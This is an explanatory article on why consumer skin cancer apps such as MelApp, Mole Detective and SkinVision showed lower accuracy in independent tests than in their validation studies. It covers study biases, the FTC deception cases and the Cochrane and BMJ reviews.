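# Why consumer skin cancer apps performed worse than their validation studies claimed

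## How a skin cancer app is tested and what its accuracy figures mean

Consumer skin cancer apps estimate from a phone photograph whether a mole or other spot may be cancer. Companies have sold them since about 2011, mostly to people with no medical training who want to know whether to see a doctor. Developers reported high accuracy, but independent researchers generally found lower accuracy or less benefit to users. Much of the difference comes from who chose the moles, who took the photographs, how the researchers established the right answer, and what they did with photographs that the app could not process.

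### Melanoma and the apps that look for it

Melanoma is a cancer of the melanocytes, the cells that give skin its colour. It is far less common than the other main skin cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, but it spreads to other organs more readily. Melanoma causes up to 75% of skin cancer deaths, according to *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020), a review of the published tests of these apps. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, estimates 112,000 new melanoma cases and 8,510 deaths in the United States in 2026.

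The case for early detection is that melanoma survival falls as the cancer spreads. Five-year relative survival, which excludes deaths from other causes, is 100% when the melanoma is confined to its original site, 76% when it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% when it has reached distant parts of the body. A cheap tool that sent people to a doctor sooner could therefore help a good deal.

To use an algorithm-based app, the user photographs a lesion (any mole, spot or growth on the skin that is being assessed), and software sorts the picture into a risk category, usually low, medium or high. The app then shows the category with some advice. SkinVision, which was on sale in Europe at the time of the 2020 review, advised users to watch for changes after a low-risk result, see a doctor after a medium one, and see a doctor as soon as possible after a high one. Mole Detective, since withdrawn,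 advised users with a medium result to monitor the mole and book a yearly dermatology appointment. Testers of a three-category app have to decide whether "medium" counts as a warning. Counting it as one increases both the number of cancers the app catches and the number of healthy people it alarms.

Other apps send the photograph to a dermatologist for assessment. Cochrane's 2018 review, *How accurate are smartphone applications ('apps') for detecting melanoma in adults?*, calls these store-and-forward apps. Testing one mainly measures how well a specialist can judge a lesion from a photograph. The disputed accuracy figures come from tests of apps that use algorithms.

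An app that makes a medical claim counts as a medical device, so a company needs a CE mark to sell it legally in the European Union. The mark does not include an accuracy figure.

### What the percentages mean

An app can miss a cancer, which may delay surgery while the cancer spreads, or it can flag a harmless lesion, which may cause anxiety and an unnecessary operation. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the app flags as suspicious, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it correctly calls low risk. A developer can raise one and lower the other by changing the threshold at which the app calls a lesion high risk. An app that flagged every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a sensitivity figure means very little without the specificity.

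The chance that an app's warning is right is called the positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that turn out to be cancer. Neither of the two figures above gives this value. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all the lesions or people tested that have the cancer.

Freeman and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 adults, 3% of whom have a melanoma, who use an app with 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity. The accuracy figures come from a study of SkinVision. The table shows the results for their example and for two other prevalences. The 18% column matches the prevalence in one of the two studies in the Cochrane review, where doctors had already decided to remove the lesions.

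| Per 1,000 adults | 3% have melanoma | 1% have melanoma | 18% have melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 30 | 10 | 180 |
| Melanomas flagged | 26 | 9 | 158 |
| Melanomas missed | 4 | 1 | 22 |
| False warnings | 204 | 208 | 172 |
| Correct low-risk results | 766 | 782 | 648 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% (one in nine) | 4% (one in 25) | 48% (about one in two) |

The app is the same in all three columns. At 3% prevalence, people without melanoma outnumber those with it by 32 to one, so a 21% error rate among them produces far more false warnings than the 26 correct ones. In the clinic column, a warning is right about half the time. A dermatologist there would find the app moderately useful, but a member of the public who got the same warning would very probably not have melanoma.

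It is unclear which column comes closest to real users. SEER reports 22.3 new melanomas per 100,000 Americans a year, so 1,000 people picked at random would have roughly one every four or five years. People who open an app because a mole worries them are presumably at higher risk, but even the 1% column assumes a much higher risk than average.

Low-risk results look better. At 3% prevalence, about 770 people receive one, and it is wrong for only four of them, mostly because melanoma is rare. An app that labeled every lesion low risk without analyzing the photograph would be right for 97% of the 1,000 people, compared with 79% for the app in the table, but it would miss all 30 melanomas. A claim of "97% accurate" that gives no sensitivity or specificity could therefore describe a useless app.

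The 88% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 26 melanomas. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 70% to 98%. In the 3% column, the number of missed melanomas could therefore be anywhere from one to nine.

### How a study can overstate accuracy

These calculations take the app's sensitivity and specificity as given. Researchers measure both by comparing the app's results with a reference standard, the method they treat as correct. The strongest is histology, in which a pathologist examines a biopsy under a microscope; a dermatologist's opinion is weaker. Researchers also decide which lesions count as correct detections. Some include premalignant lesions, growths that are not yet cancer but can become cancer, so the sensitivity they calculate is not the app's sensitivity for melanoma.

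Selection bias arises when researchers choose cases in a way that makes the app look better or worse than it would on its users' lesions. One study in the 2020 review left out lesions that were difficult to diagnose, so it could not show how its three apps handled the moles users most need help with. This bias is severe when researchers collect known cancers from one source and known harmless lesions from another, which is called a case-control design. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes this as comparing the "sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". It cites a survey of 184 accuracy studies in which case-control designs overestimated performance threefold, measured in odds, compared with studies that recruited everyone from one group. A case-control study also cannot yield a positive predictive value, because the researchers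 set the ratio of cancers to harmless lesions.

Even with careful selection, an app's sensitivity or specificity changes with the mix of easy and hard lesions, which is called the spectrum effect. Errors cluster among lesions near the cut-off between harmless and malignant. A study full of advanced melanomas and ordinary moles produces excellent figures because it has far fewer of these lesions than a group of users with small, early melanomas. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity when studied in hospital patients with the infection and unrelated controls, but 72% and 92% in the general population. In a doctor's surgery where 10% of patients have the infection, a positive result would be right 78%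 of the time based on the hospital figures, but only 50% based on the population figures. Adjusting for prevalence alone, as the table above does, therefore corrects only part of the error.

It is easier to predict that the effect will occur than which direction it will take. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that a test moved to a population with less disease will typically lose sensitivity and gain specificity, which would mean fewer false alarms for app users. Freeman and colleagues expected accuracy to be poorer in everyday use because many of the studies included only moles and similar pigmented lesions, whereas the public has a much wider range of skin conditions to photograph. An algorithm may do badly on a wart or a patch of psoriasis if its developers never tested it on one.

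Differential verification means checking some lesions by biopsy and others by a weaker method, which can cause missed cancers to be counted as harmless. Suppose, in the 3% example, that surgeons biopsy every lesion the app flags, while a dermatologist only looks at the rest and judges two of the four missed melanomas harmless. The app has still found 26 of 30 melanomas, but the published result is 26 of 28, or 93%. Pavlou and colleagues note that reserving the better method for positive results inflates specificity as well as sensitivity. Other arrangements can lower the figures, according to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods.

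Some photographs are unevaluable, meaning that the app returns no result, perhaps because of blur or hair. Say an app returns nothing for five of 30 melanomas and flags 22 of the other 25. If the researchers exclude the five, sensitivity is 88%. If they count them as misses, it is 73%, which reflects the fact that users with those melanomas got no warning. In the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, the share of unevaluable images ranged from 1.6% to 45%. Pavlou and colleagues recommend an approach called "intention to diagnose", which counts a failure on a cancer as a miss and a failure on a harmless lesion as a false alarm. This is harsh on an app that just prompts the user to take another photograph, so a fair report would also give the number of attempts each lesion needed.

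### The reviewers' checklist and the ideal study

Reviewers look for these faults with a standard checklist from the University of Bristol, *QUADAS-2* (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), which covers four areas. For patient selection, they check whether the study enrolled patients consecutively or at random and avoided a case-control design. For the index test (here, the app), they mainly check whether the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance and whether the person running the app already knew the diagnosis. The reference standard has to be likely to classify lesions correctly, and the person applying it must not know the app's result. For flow and timing, reviewers check whether every patient had the same reference standard and whether the analysis included all patients.

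The reviewer rates the risk of bias in each area as high, low or unclear, and separately rates the first three areas for applicability, meaning how well the study matches the situation under review. A study can have a low risk of bias but poor applicability. For example, if a surgeon chose and photographed the moles and the biopsies were flawless, the results are trustworthy for surgeons' photographs but may not apply to photographs that consumers take themselves.

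*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), the successor to QUADAS-2, came out in February 2026. Reviewers using it first describe the ideal trial for their question, then judge each accuracy figure against that trial, rather than giving one judgement for a whole study as they did with QUADAS-2. The change suits apps well, since a single paper may report several figures for different versions or cut-offs. The published reviews of skin cancer apps up to 2020 used QUADAS-2 or a checklist based on it.

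Freeman and colleagues had already described their own ideal study. Researchers would recruit a representative group of people worried about a lesion, who would use the app on their own phones. Someone who had not seen the app's result would then diagnose each lesion, by histology if it was removed and by follow-up if not. The report would include every lesion, even those whose photographs failed.

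None of the nine studies in their review met this standard, probably because meeting it would take a very large study. If 1% of users have a melanoma, a study needs 10,000 users to find 100 melanomas, and even then the estimate of sensitivity would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Researchers cannot ethically biopsy thousands of harmless moles, so they would have to trace the users and examine them again later. An archive of photographs of lesions that pathologists have already diagnosed costs far less and is available immediately.

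### Four questions that testing can answer

Studies of these apps address four different questions, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the next.

1. How accurate is the algorithm on stored images? Researchers run the software on archived photographs with known diagnoses. This can expose a bad algorithm quickly, but somebody has usually picked the pictures for quality.
2. How accurate is the app in a clinic? Doctors or researchers photograph patients' lesions with a phone and compare the result with a diagnosis. The lesions are fresh, but the patients have mostly come through a referral and the person holding the phone has had practice.
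3. How accurate is it in users' hands? People choose their own lesions and take their own photographs, in their own bathrooms, with whatever phone they have.
4. Does having the app improve anyone's health? Here the measure is what happens to people afterwards, such as how advanced their cancers are when doctors find them.

The third question includes a failure that sensitivity does not capture, which is that the user may not photograph the dangerous lesion. Dermatologists and GPs interviewed for *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population* (2025) doubted that lay people can tell which of their lesions are suspicious, and worried that app users never have their whole skin examined. If someone with an unnoticed melanoma on their back photographs a harmless mole on their arm and the app rates it low-risk, a study that counts lesions would record that result as correct.

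The fourth question needs a different kind of study because, as *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (2012) points out, accuracy studies are not directly linked to patient outcomes. A trial can measure the app's effect on outcomes by giving it to some people at random and withholding it from others. There is little evidence that better detection helps patients, even when doctors do the checking. In *Screening for Skin Cancer* (2023), the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, concluded that it could not weigh the benefits and harms of clinicians' visual skin checks in people without symptoms.

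American melanoma figures show why a trial of an app would have to count advanced cancers or deaths, not just detected cancers. In the registries that SEER has followed longest, new melanomas rose from 8.8 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 28.3 in 2023, while the national death rate was about 2 per 100,000 in both years. Melanoma could have become more common while treatment improved, or more frequent skin checks could have found melanomas that would never have killed anyone. Survival rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, because an earlier diagnosis lengthens the time from diagnosis to death even when the date of death stays the same.

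## MelApp and Mole Detective: the first apps and the US deception cases

MelApp and Mole Detective were among the first skin cancer apps sold in the United States. Health Discovery Corporation launched MelApp in 2011 for $1.99. Kristi Kimball's company, New Consumer Solutions, launched Mole Detective in January 2012, and L Health, a British company run by Avrom "Avi" Lasarow, took over its marketing that August. US sales of Mole Detective for 2012 and 2013 exceeded $50,000, according to Mondaq's *Marketer to Pay $58K to FTC for Allegedly Deceptive Mobile Apps* (2015). The app cost up to $4.99, so people bought it at least 10,000 times.

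### What the apps did and what the ads promised

Users of both apps photographed a mole and entered other information about it, and the app then rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high. Mole Detective was advertised as automating the ABCDE rule, a checklist that doctors teach to the public: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large diameter (usually over 6 mm) and evolution (change over time). The app "does the work for you", according to marketing material quoted in Consumerist's *Feds Warn* (2015). Other advertising, quoted in MobiHealthNews' *FTC fines two melanoma risk detection apps, MelApp and Mole Detective*, cited the app's "shape recognition software" and promised that it would "save lives".

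MelApp's ads described "state-of-the-art mathematical algorithms" and pattern recognition, and called the app "validated". One of the app's screens asked the user to outline the mole, so the rating presumably depended partly on how carefully the user traced it.

Software can measure asymmetry more consistently than people can. But it cannot detect change over time from a single photograph, or reliably measure diameter without a ruler in the picture. Some melanomas are also small, round and evenly coloured, so an app could miss them even if it measured every item on the checklist perfectly.

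### The Pittsburgh test of four apps

*Diagnostic inaccuracy of smartphone applications for melanoma detection* (Wolf et al., 2013) tested four apps at the University of Pittsburgh, using stored photographs that clinic staff had taken of suspicious lesions before removal. Every lesion therefore had a histological diagnosis. Of the 60 melanomas, 44 were invasive and 16 were in situ (confined to the outer layer of the skin). The 128 harmless lesions included 94 moles and 20 seborrhoeic keratoses, which are common warty growths.

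Three of the apps used algorithms. The fourth sent the photograph to a dermatologist, who replied within 24 hours, for $5 per image according to the university's medical centre, UPMC (2013). Wolf and colleagues did not name the apps, so it is unclear whether MelApp or Mole Detective was among them. The counts below come from the full text of the Cochrane review *Smartphone applications for triaging adults with skin lesions* (Chuchu, Takwoingi and colleagues, 2018).

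| App, and the result that counts as a warning | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Lesions with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App 1, "problematic" | 42 of 60 | 74 of 122 | 70% | 39% | 6 |
| App 2, "melanoma" | 40 of 58 | 80 of 127 | 69% | 37% | 3 |
| App 3, "high risk" only | 4 of 59 | 7 of 111 | 7% | 94% | 18 |
| App 3, "high" or "medium risk" | 32 of 59 | 43 of 111 | 54% | 61% | 18 |
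| App 4, dermatologist's "atypical" | 53 of 54 | 73 of 105 | 98% | 30% | 29 |

Apps 1 and 2 missed about three in ten melanomas and flagged most of the harmless lesions. App 1 gave a warning for 70% of the melanomas and 61% of the harmless lesions, a gap small enough to be due to chance. App 2 gave a warning for 69% and 63%, respectively. Melanomas made up 31% of the lesions that app 2 rated and 33% of those it flagged, so a warning barely raised the chance that a lesion was a melanoma.

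App 3 has the highest specificity in the table, 94%, because it rarely rated any lesion high risk. It gave that rating to 7% of the melanomas and 6% of the harmless lesions. Counting "medium" as a warning raised its sensitivity to 54% but added 36 false warnings.

The dermatologist did much better, partly by being cautious. The dermatologist called 126 of the 159 lesions that received an answer "atypical", and flagged a larger share of the harmless ones than any algorithm did. Caution does not explain the whole difference, because if app 1 had flagged extra lesions at random until it gave false warnings as often as the dermatologist, it would have caught about 77% of the melanomas, compared with the dermatologist's 98%. Only one of the 33 lesions the dermatologist called "typical" was a melanoma.

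The 98% sensitivity excludes six melanomas for which the dermatologist asked for another photograph or could not decide. Counting them as misses would lower it to 88%.

### Which lesions the Pittsburgh team left out

Wolf and colleagues began with 390 images and excluded 202 because the picture was of poor quality, showed something that could identify the patient, or lacked enough clinical or histological information. They also left out uncommon lesions, moles with moderate or severe abnormalities, and cases in which the pathologist could not rule melanoma in or out. These exclusions probably made all four apps look better than they would have on the clinic's full range of patients, because software would be likely to get such lesions wrong or fail to process them.

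The spectrum effect probably raised sensitivity as well. Chuchu and colleagues argue that lesions a doctor has chosen for removal are more severe than the ones that app users would photograph.

Other features of the test also put the apps at a disadvantage. Even the harmless lesions had worried a doctor, so they were harder to identify as harmless than the ordinary moles and freckles on most people's skin, and specificity might well be higher at home. The researchers gave the apps only photographs, which would handicap any app that relied on the user's answers to questions. An app designed for phone pictures taken at a set distance might also do worse on archived clinic photographs.

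The low specificities are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a typical user would get. The missed melanomas are harder to dismiss, because the pictures were good and the difficult cases had been excluded.

### Two small tests of named apps

Robson, Blackford and Roberts (2012) tested MelApp on 35 pigmented lesions from 31 patients whose GPs had referred them to an urgent cancer clinic in the UK. Freeman and colleagues report that the app could not evaluate 14 of the lesions and that only two of the remaining 21 were melanomas. About half the lesions had a histological diagnosis, while the others had only a clinician's assessment.

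With only two melanomas in the study, the measured sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If an app catches one of the two, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. Chuchu and colleagues excluded the study because they required at least five melanomas. The study's more useful result is that MelApp gave no answer for 40% of the lesions, even though a clinician took the photographs. A customer at home would be unlikely to do better.

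Chadwick, Loescher and colleagues (2014) tested five apps on stored images of five melanomas and ten harmless moles. The apps were MelApp, Mole Detective, SpotMole Plus, Dr Mole Premium and SkinScan, the predecessor of SkinVision. Sensitivity ranged from 0% to 80%, according to *Skin cancer detection by one click*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia* by members of the same team. SkinScan rated none of the five melanomas high risk and only one medium risk.

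Each melanoma in this test changes an app's sensitivity by 20 percentage points, so the test cannot rank the apps. Freeman and colleagues note that different apps gave conflicting advice about the same lesions, so at least some of the advice was wrong whatever the true diagnosis. They put MelApp's sensitivity at 25% to 50% across the two studies. Mole Detective, Dr Mole and SpotMole were weak on specificity, at 20% to 60%. The researchers had also excluded any image that an app could not analyse after ten attempts, which is more attempts than most customers would make.

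### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

On 23 February 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, announced two cases. It brought an administrative complaint against Health Discovery Corporation over MelApp, and it sued Kimball, Lasarow and their companies in federal court in Chicago over Mole Detective.

The FTC alleged that the marketers deceptively claimed their apps could accurately analyse melanoma risk, even in the early stages of the disease. Health Discovery had also claimed that science had proved MelApp's accuracy, according to a later FTC announcement. In both cases the agency charged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence. American advertising law requires a company to have support for a health claim when it makes the claim, so the FTC did not need to show how many melanomas either app missed.

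Health Discovery, Kimball and New Consumer Solutions agreed to settlements that barred them from claiming that any device detects or diagnoses melanoma, unless the claim is not misleading and rests on "competent and reliable scientific evidence" from clinical tests of the device on people. The settlements did not ban the apps themselves. MelApp's order applied the same standard to claims that a device improves the user's chances of early detection. Maureen Ohlhausen, the only commissioner who voted against the settlements, described the required tests as rigorous, well accepted and blinded. Under that wording, a developer probably could not support a claim with stored photographs alone.

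Health Discovery had to give up only $17,963, and Kimball and her company only $3,930. The court entered a default judgment against L Health in May 2015. Lasarow settled in August, with a judgment of $58,623.42 that the FTC agreed to suspend because he could not pay. Jessica Rich, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency had found no scientific support for Mole Detective's risk ratings.

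In their *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order*, Kimball and New Consumer Solutions neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Two years earlier, when Live Science asked about the Pittsburgh results for *Smartphone Apps for Skin Cancer*, Lasarow had defended Mole Detective by saying its main goal was to increase awareness of the dangers of melanoma. The ads, however, offered customers an analysis of their own moles. The apps in the Pittsburgh study carried disclaimers that the information was for educational purposes only. UPMC reported that the researchers were concerned patients might rely on the results anyway, particularly those without health insurance.

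### The dispute over how much proof to require

The commissioners approved each action by four votes to one. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2015) agreed that the companies had no support for claiming that the apps judged risk more accurately than an unaided person using the ABCDE checklist. She would have backed a complaint limited to that claim. She objected that the actual complaints accused the ads of promising accuracy but did not specify how much accuracy, or "compared to what".

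Under the FTC's own precedent, the evidence a company needs depends on the product, the claim, the benefit if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. An app that claims to match a dermatologist needs strong evidence, while one that claims to improve slightly on self-examination might need less. Ohlhausen saw little reason to think customers had taken the ads to be making the stronger claim. The ads never offered the apps as a replacement for a dermatologist, and both apps stressed regular visits to one. The FTC had produced no evidence of how consumers read the ads. She feared that the agency would discourage developers from making health apps that were less accurate than a doctor but still useful.

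Three of the four commissioners in the majority replied in a joint statement, which Ohlhausen quotes. They thought it reasonable to read the ads as claiming that the automated assessment was as accurate as a dermatologist's, but they denied that the orders required that level of accuracy. If testing showed that an app was accurate 60% of the time, its marketers could advertise that figure, provided the ad did not suggest anything stronger.

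Ohlhausen was right that the complaints left the comparison vague. Her description of the apps as "relatively safe" is harder to accept, because a false low-risk result can delay the removal of a melanoma. The existing studies also did not support even the modest claim she had in mind. The Pittsburgh study and the two smaller ones compared the apps' results with diagnoses, and none compared app users with people who applied the checklist themselves.

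Like any single accuracy figure, the majority's 60% example does not show how many melanomas an app misses. In the Pittsburgh results, app 3 classified 108 of 170 lesions correctly (64%) when only "high risk" counted as a warning, but it missed 55 of 59 melanomas. The dermatologist's app was only 53% accurate on the lesions it assessed, yet the dermatologist missed just one of 54 melanomas. The FTC could still have challenged a 64% claim as misleading, but its orders did not require marketers to publish sensitivity and specificity separately.

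The orders also did not set a minimum for either figure. How many melanomas an app may miss and still go on sale is a question for medical device law. The orders required these marketers to have clinical evidence before they advertised melanoma detection, and showed other companies that the FTC might ask them for the same. MelApp and Mole Detective both left the market after the FTC's investigations, but the orders did not bind the makers of other apps.

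## What the Cochrane review and its 2020 update found in the validation studies

Two systematic reviews, written by much the same team, collected the published accuracy tests of skin cancer apps. The first, from 2018, was for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The second, published in the *BMJ* in 2020, updated and widened it. Neither gives an overall accuracy figure for the apps, because the reviewers thought the studies were too few and too flawed to average. Both describe how each study arrived at its numbers, which is more useful than an average would have been.

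### The 2018 Cochrane review

Chuchu and colleagues asked how accurately apps could rule out melanoma in adults worried about a suspicious lesion. Apps need to do this reliably because people who get a low-risk result may not see a doctor. The reviewers searched medical databases and trial registers up to August 2016, considered 16 studies and included two. They excluded two studies because they had fewer than five melanomas, and another two because the developers had not separated the images used to build the algorithm from those used to test it. A survey of the app stores had counted 39 melanoma apps in July 2014, but the reviewers found acceptable accuracy tests for just five apps.

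One of the two studies was the Pittsburgh test, whose co-author Jacqueline Moreau also worked on the review. The other, *Accuracy of a smartphone application using fractal image analysis of pigmented moles* (Maier, Kulichova and colleagues, 2014), tested SkinVision in Munich. Together they covered 332 lesions, including 86 melanomas.

Four of the five apps used algorithms. Their sensitivity ranged from 7% to 73%, so each missed between seven and 55 melanomas. Their specificity ranged from 37% to 94%. SkinVision had the highest sensitivity. The Pittsburgh app that hardly ever rated a lesion high risk had the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity. Across all five apps, between 2% and 18% of the lesions submitted got no usable result, and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures.

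The reviewers rated both studies at high risk of bias because of how they selected lesions and because they excluded failed analyses. They were satisfied with how the researchers ran the software, which had no access to the diagnosis and used cut-offs fixed in advance.

The Cochrane reviewers concluded that algorithm apps had "not yet demonstrated sufficient promise" and were very likely to miss melanomas, though they could not reliably estimate how well the apps worked. These conclusions are compatible because choosing lesions that doctors already suspected, and leaving out the failures, should both have raised the measured sensitivity. Missing a quarter or more of the melanomas under those conditions counts against an app, even though nobody can say what the figure would be at home. The reviewers added that newer apps and better studies could change their conclusions substantially.

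### The 2020 update

Freeman and colleagues extended the search to 10 April 2019 and looked for any skin cancer, not only melanoma. They also accepted studies that compared the app with a dermatologist's advice and studies too small for the Cochrane review. They read 80 papers in full and kept nine. They most often rejected papers because they had not tested a suitable app. Eighteen did not evaluate a smartphone app, and six described the development of a new one without an independent test.

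Three of the nine were the Pittsburgh study and the two small tests of MelApp and its rivals. A fourth, by Dorairaj and colleagues (2017), tested an app on 32 Irish patients, and its authors could not tell the reviewers which app it was. The remaining five all tested SkinVision. Besides the Munich study, these were:

- a Dutch hospital study by Thissen, Udrea and colleagues (2017), in *mHealth App for Risk Assessment of Pigmented and Nonpigmented Skin Lesions*;
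- a test at a public skin cancer day by Chung, van der Sande and colleagues (2018), in *Geautomatiseerde analyse van huidkanker-app onbetrouwbaar* ("Automated analysis of skin cancer app unreliable");
- a pilot study at a Dutch clinic for pigmented lesions by Nabil, Bergman and Kukutsch (2017);
- an Australian study by Ngoo, Finnane and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of smartphone applications in high-risk pigmented lesions*, which also tested SpotMole and Dr Mole.

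| Study | Who chose the lesion | Who took the photograph | Reference standard | Images left out | Lesions that should get a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Clinician | Clinician (archive) | Histology | 2% to 10%, after 202 of 390 pictures had already gone | 60 melanomas among 188 |
| Robson | Not reported | Clinician | Histology for 49%, clinician's opinion for the rest | 40% | 2 melanomas among 21 |
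| Chadwick | Clinician | Clinician (archive) | Histology | Removed beforehand, number not reported | 5 melanomas among 15 |
| Dorairaj | Not reported | Clinician | Histology | 19% | 9 melanomas among 26 |
| Maier | Clinician | Clinician | Histology | 26% (10% poor pictures, 16% conflicting results) | 26 melanomas among 144 |
| Thissen | Clinician | Clinician | Histology for 38%, clinician's opinion for the rest | None | 35 malignant or premalignant among 108, including 3 melanomas |
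| Chung | Member of the public | Researcher | Dermatologist's opinion | 45% | 9 judged malignant or premalignant among 109 |
| Nabil | Patient | Clinician | Dermatologist's opinion | None reported | 8 judged to need histology among 151 |
| Ngoo | Clinician | Clinician | Dermatologist's opinion, from images | SkinVision: 14% on iPhone, 18% on Android | 42 judged to need a consultation among 57 |

The first six studies included only 105 melanomas in total, 60 of them from Pittsburgh. The last column shows why the reviewers did not pool the results. A "correct" warning means a melanoma in one row, possibly a patch of sun-damaged skin in another, and a lesion that a dermatologist wanted to see in person in a third. The studies also tested different apps and different versions of SkinVision, and they treated medium-risk results differently, so an average would not describe any app that a person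 could download.

### Munich: when three photographs disagree

Maier and colleagues recruited patients who were about to have moles removed, and photographed each mole at least three times with a phone. They reported 73% sensitivity and 83% specificity for the early SkinVision app, which used fractal analysis to measure how irregular a pattern is at different scales. SkinVision part-funded the study, and two of the researchers had consulted for the company, including Andreea Udrea, who had advised on the algorithm.

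The study started with 195 moles, including 40 melanomas, but its accuracy figures cover only 144 moles, including 26 melanomas. The researchers dropped 20 moles because the pictures were poor and another 31 because photographs of the same mole gave conflicting results. For 13 of the 31, the results were two steps apart, apparently with some photographs rated high risk and others low. For the other 18, no result had a majority, for example because the three photographs were rated high, medium and low.

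If a picture is poor, an app can prompt the user to take another. Conflicting results for the same mole are more serious because the app returned an answer each time. A person at home who takes one picture of such a mole can't know that a second might reverse the result. By excluding these moles, the researchers measured the app's accuracy only on moles for which it gave consistent results.

The exclusions also removed a larger share of the melanomas (14 of 40, or 35%) than of the harmless moles (37 of 155, or 24%). The app flagged 19 of the remaining 26 melanomas, which gives the published sensitivity of 73%. Across all 40, sensitivity would have been 48% if the app had missed all 14 excluded melanomas and 83% if it had flagged them all. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, so the published one could be too high or too low.

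Dermatologists who examined the same 144 moles in person did better than the app. Chuchu and colleagues calculate that the dermatologists recognised 22 of the 26 melanomas and wrongly suspected three of the 118 harmless moles, while the app wrongly suspected 20. The comparison is slightly unfair to the app, because it was flagging lesions at high risk of being melanoma while the dermatologists were making a diagnosis. However, the study also excluded moles that the app had trouble with, which favoured the app.

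### Eindhoven: a wider range of lesions

All the Munich lesions were melanocytic, meaning they arose from pigment cells. Thissen and colleagues wanted to know how SkinVision handled other lesions that people might photograph. At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, they collected 341 lesions, used the first 233 to recalibrate the algorithm, and tested it on the other 108. The app was meant to flag 35 of these, of which only three were melanomas. The rest included 16 basal cell carcinomas and eight actinic keratoses, which are premalignant lesions caused by sun damage. The harmless lesions included psoriasis, scars and inflamed hair follicles.

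The researchers tested three versions of the app on these lesions and ran the recalibrated algorithm on the old Munich set. The percentages below come from Freeman and colleagues, who counted only "high risk" as a warning. The numbers of lesions are calculated from those percentages.

| Lesions and version of SkinVision | Cancers flagged | Harmless lesions flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
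| Munich, original | 19 of 26 | 20 of 118 | 73% | 83% |
| Munich, recalibrated | 23 of 26 | about 25 of 118 | 88% | 79% |
| Eindhoven, original | 9 of 35 | 18 of 73 | 26% | 75% |
| Eindhoven, recalibrated | 25 of 35 | 32 of 73 | 71% | 56% |
| Eindhoven, recalibrated with questionnaire | 28 of 35 | 16 of 73 | 80% | 78% |

("Cancers" in the Eindhoven rows includes premalignant lesions.)

The original app performed about as well as chance on the Eindhoven lesions, flagging 26% of the cancers and 25% of the harmless lesions. It rated only one of the three melanomas high risk. A user with a basal cell carcinoma could not have learned this from the 73% reported in Munich, because that study included no such lesions.

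Recalibration raised the app's sensitivity by 45 percentage points and lowered its specificity by 19, which meant 16 more cancers found and 14 more false alarms. Some of the gain in sensitivity probably came from flagging more lesions overall, but not all of it, since the recalibrated app flagged 71% of the cancers and 44% of the harmless lesions.

The questionnaire, which covered the lesion's texture, colour, shape, size and symptoms, then improved both figures. Changing a threshold cannot improve both at once, so the answers must have added information that was not in the photograph. But patients in a dermatology department may answer such questions differently from people at home, particularly if a doctor has already told them what the lesion might be, and the study could not test for this.

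There are other reasons to be careful with the 80%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 92%, and because the study included only three melanomas, the figure gives almost no information about melanoma. Differential verification, the use of different methods to confirm different diagnoses, may also have affected it. Pathologists had examined 38% of the 108 lesions, including 30 of the 35 cancers, which leaves only about 11 of the 73 harmless lesions. Doctors judged the rest by eye, although many were obviously harmless. On the other hand, the study by Thissen and colleagues was the only one of the nine that clearly excluded no images because of poor quality.

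The 80% and 78% became the best-known figures from the *BMJ* review. They come only from the 108 Eindhoven lesions, and from the most favourable of the three versions tested on them. A reader could easily take the figures as the result of all three SkinVision studies, because the abstract gives them straight after stating that three studies had evaluated the app on 267 lesions, 66 of them malignant or premalignant.

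The reviewers' worked example of 1,000 adults used the 88% and 79% from the second row instead. Those figures are for melanoma, which suits the example better, but they come from moles that remained after the Munich exclusions. Udrea was an author of both papers, so one of the people revising the algorithm knew the Munich results. A new set of melanomas would have been a stronger test of the revised algorithm.

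SkinVision told people with a medium result, as well as those with a high one, to consult a doctor, so counting only "high risk" as a warning understates the sensitivity of its advice. When the reviewers counted medium results as warnings too, sensitivity rose by 17 to 57 percentage points, depending on the version and the lesions. Specificity fell by 11 to 45 points.

### Dermatologists' advice as the standard

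Chung, Nabil and Ngoo compared SkinVision's rating of each lesion with what a dermatologist would do about it, and did not try to establish whether the lesion was cancer. This is defensible because the app is meant to tell people whether to see a doctor. It also allows researchers to include ordinary moles that no surgeon would remove.

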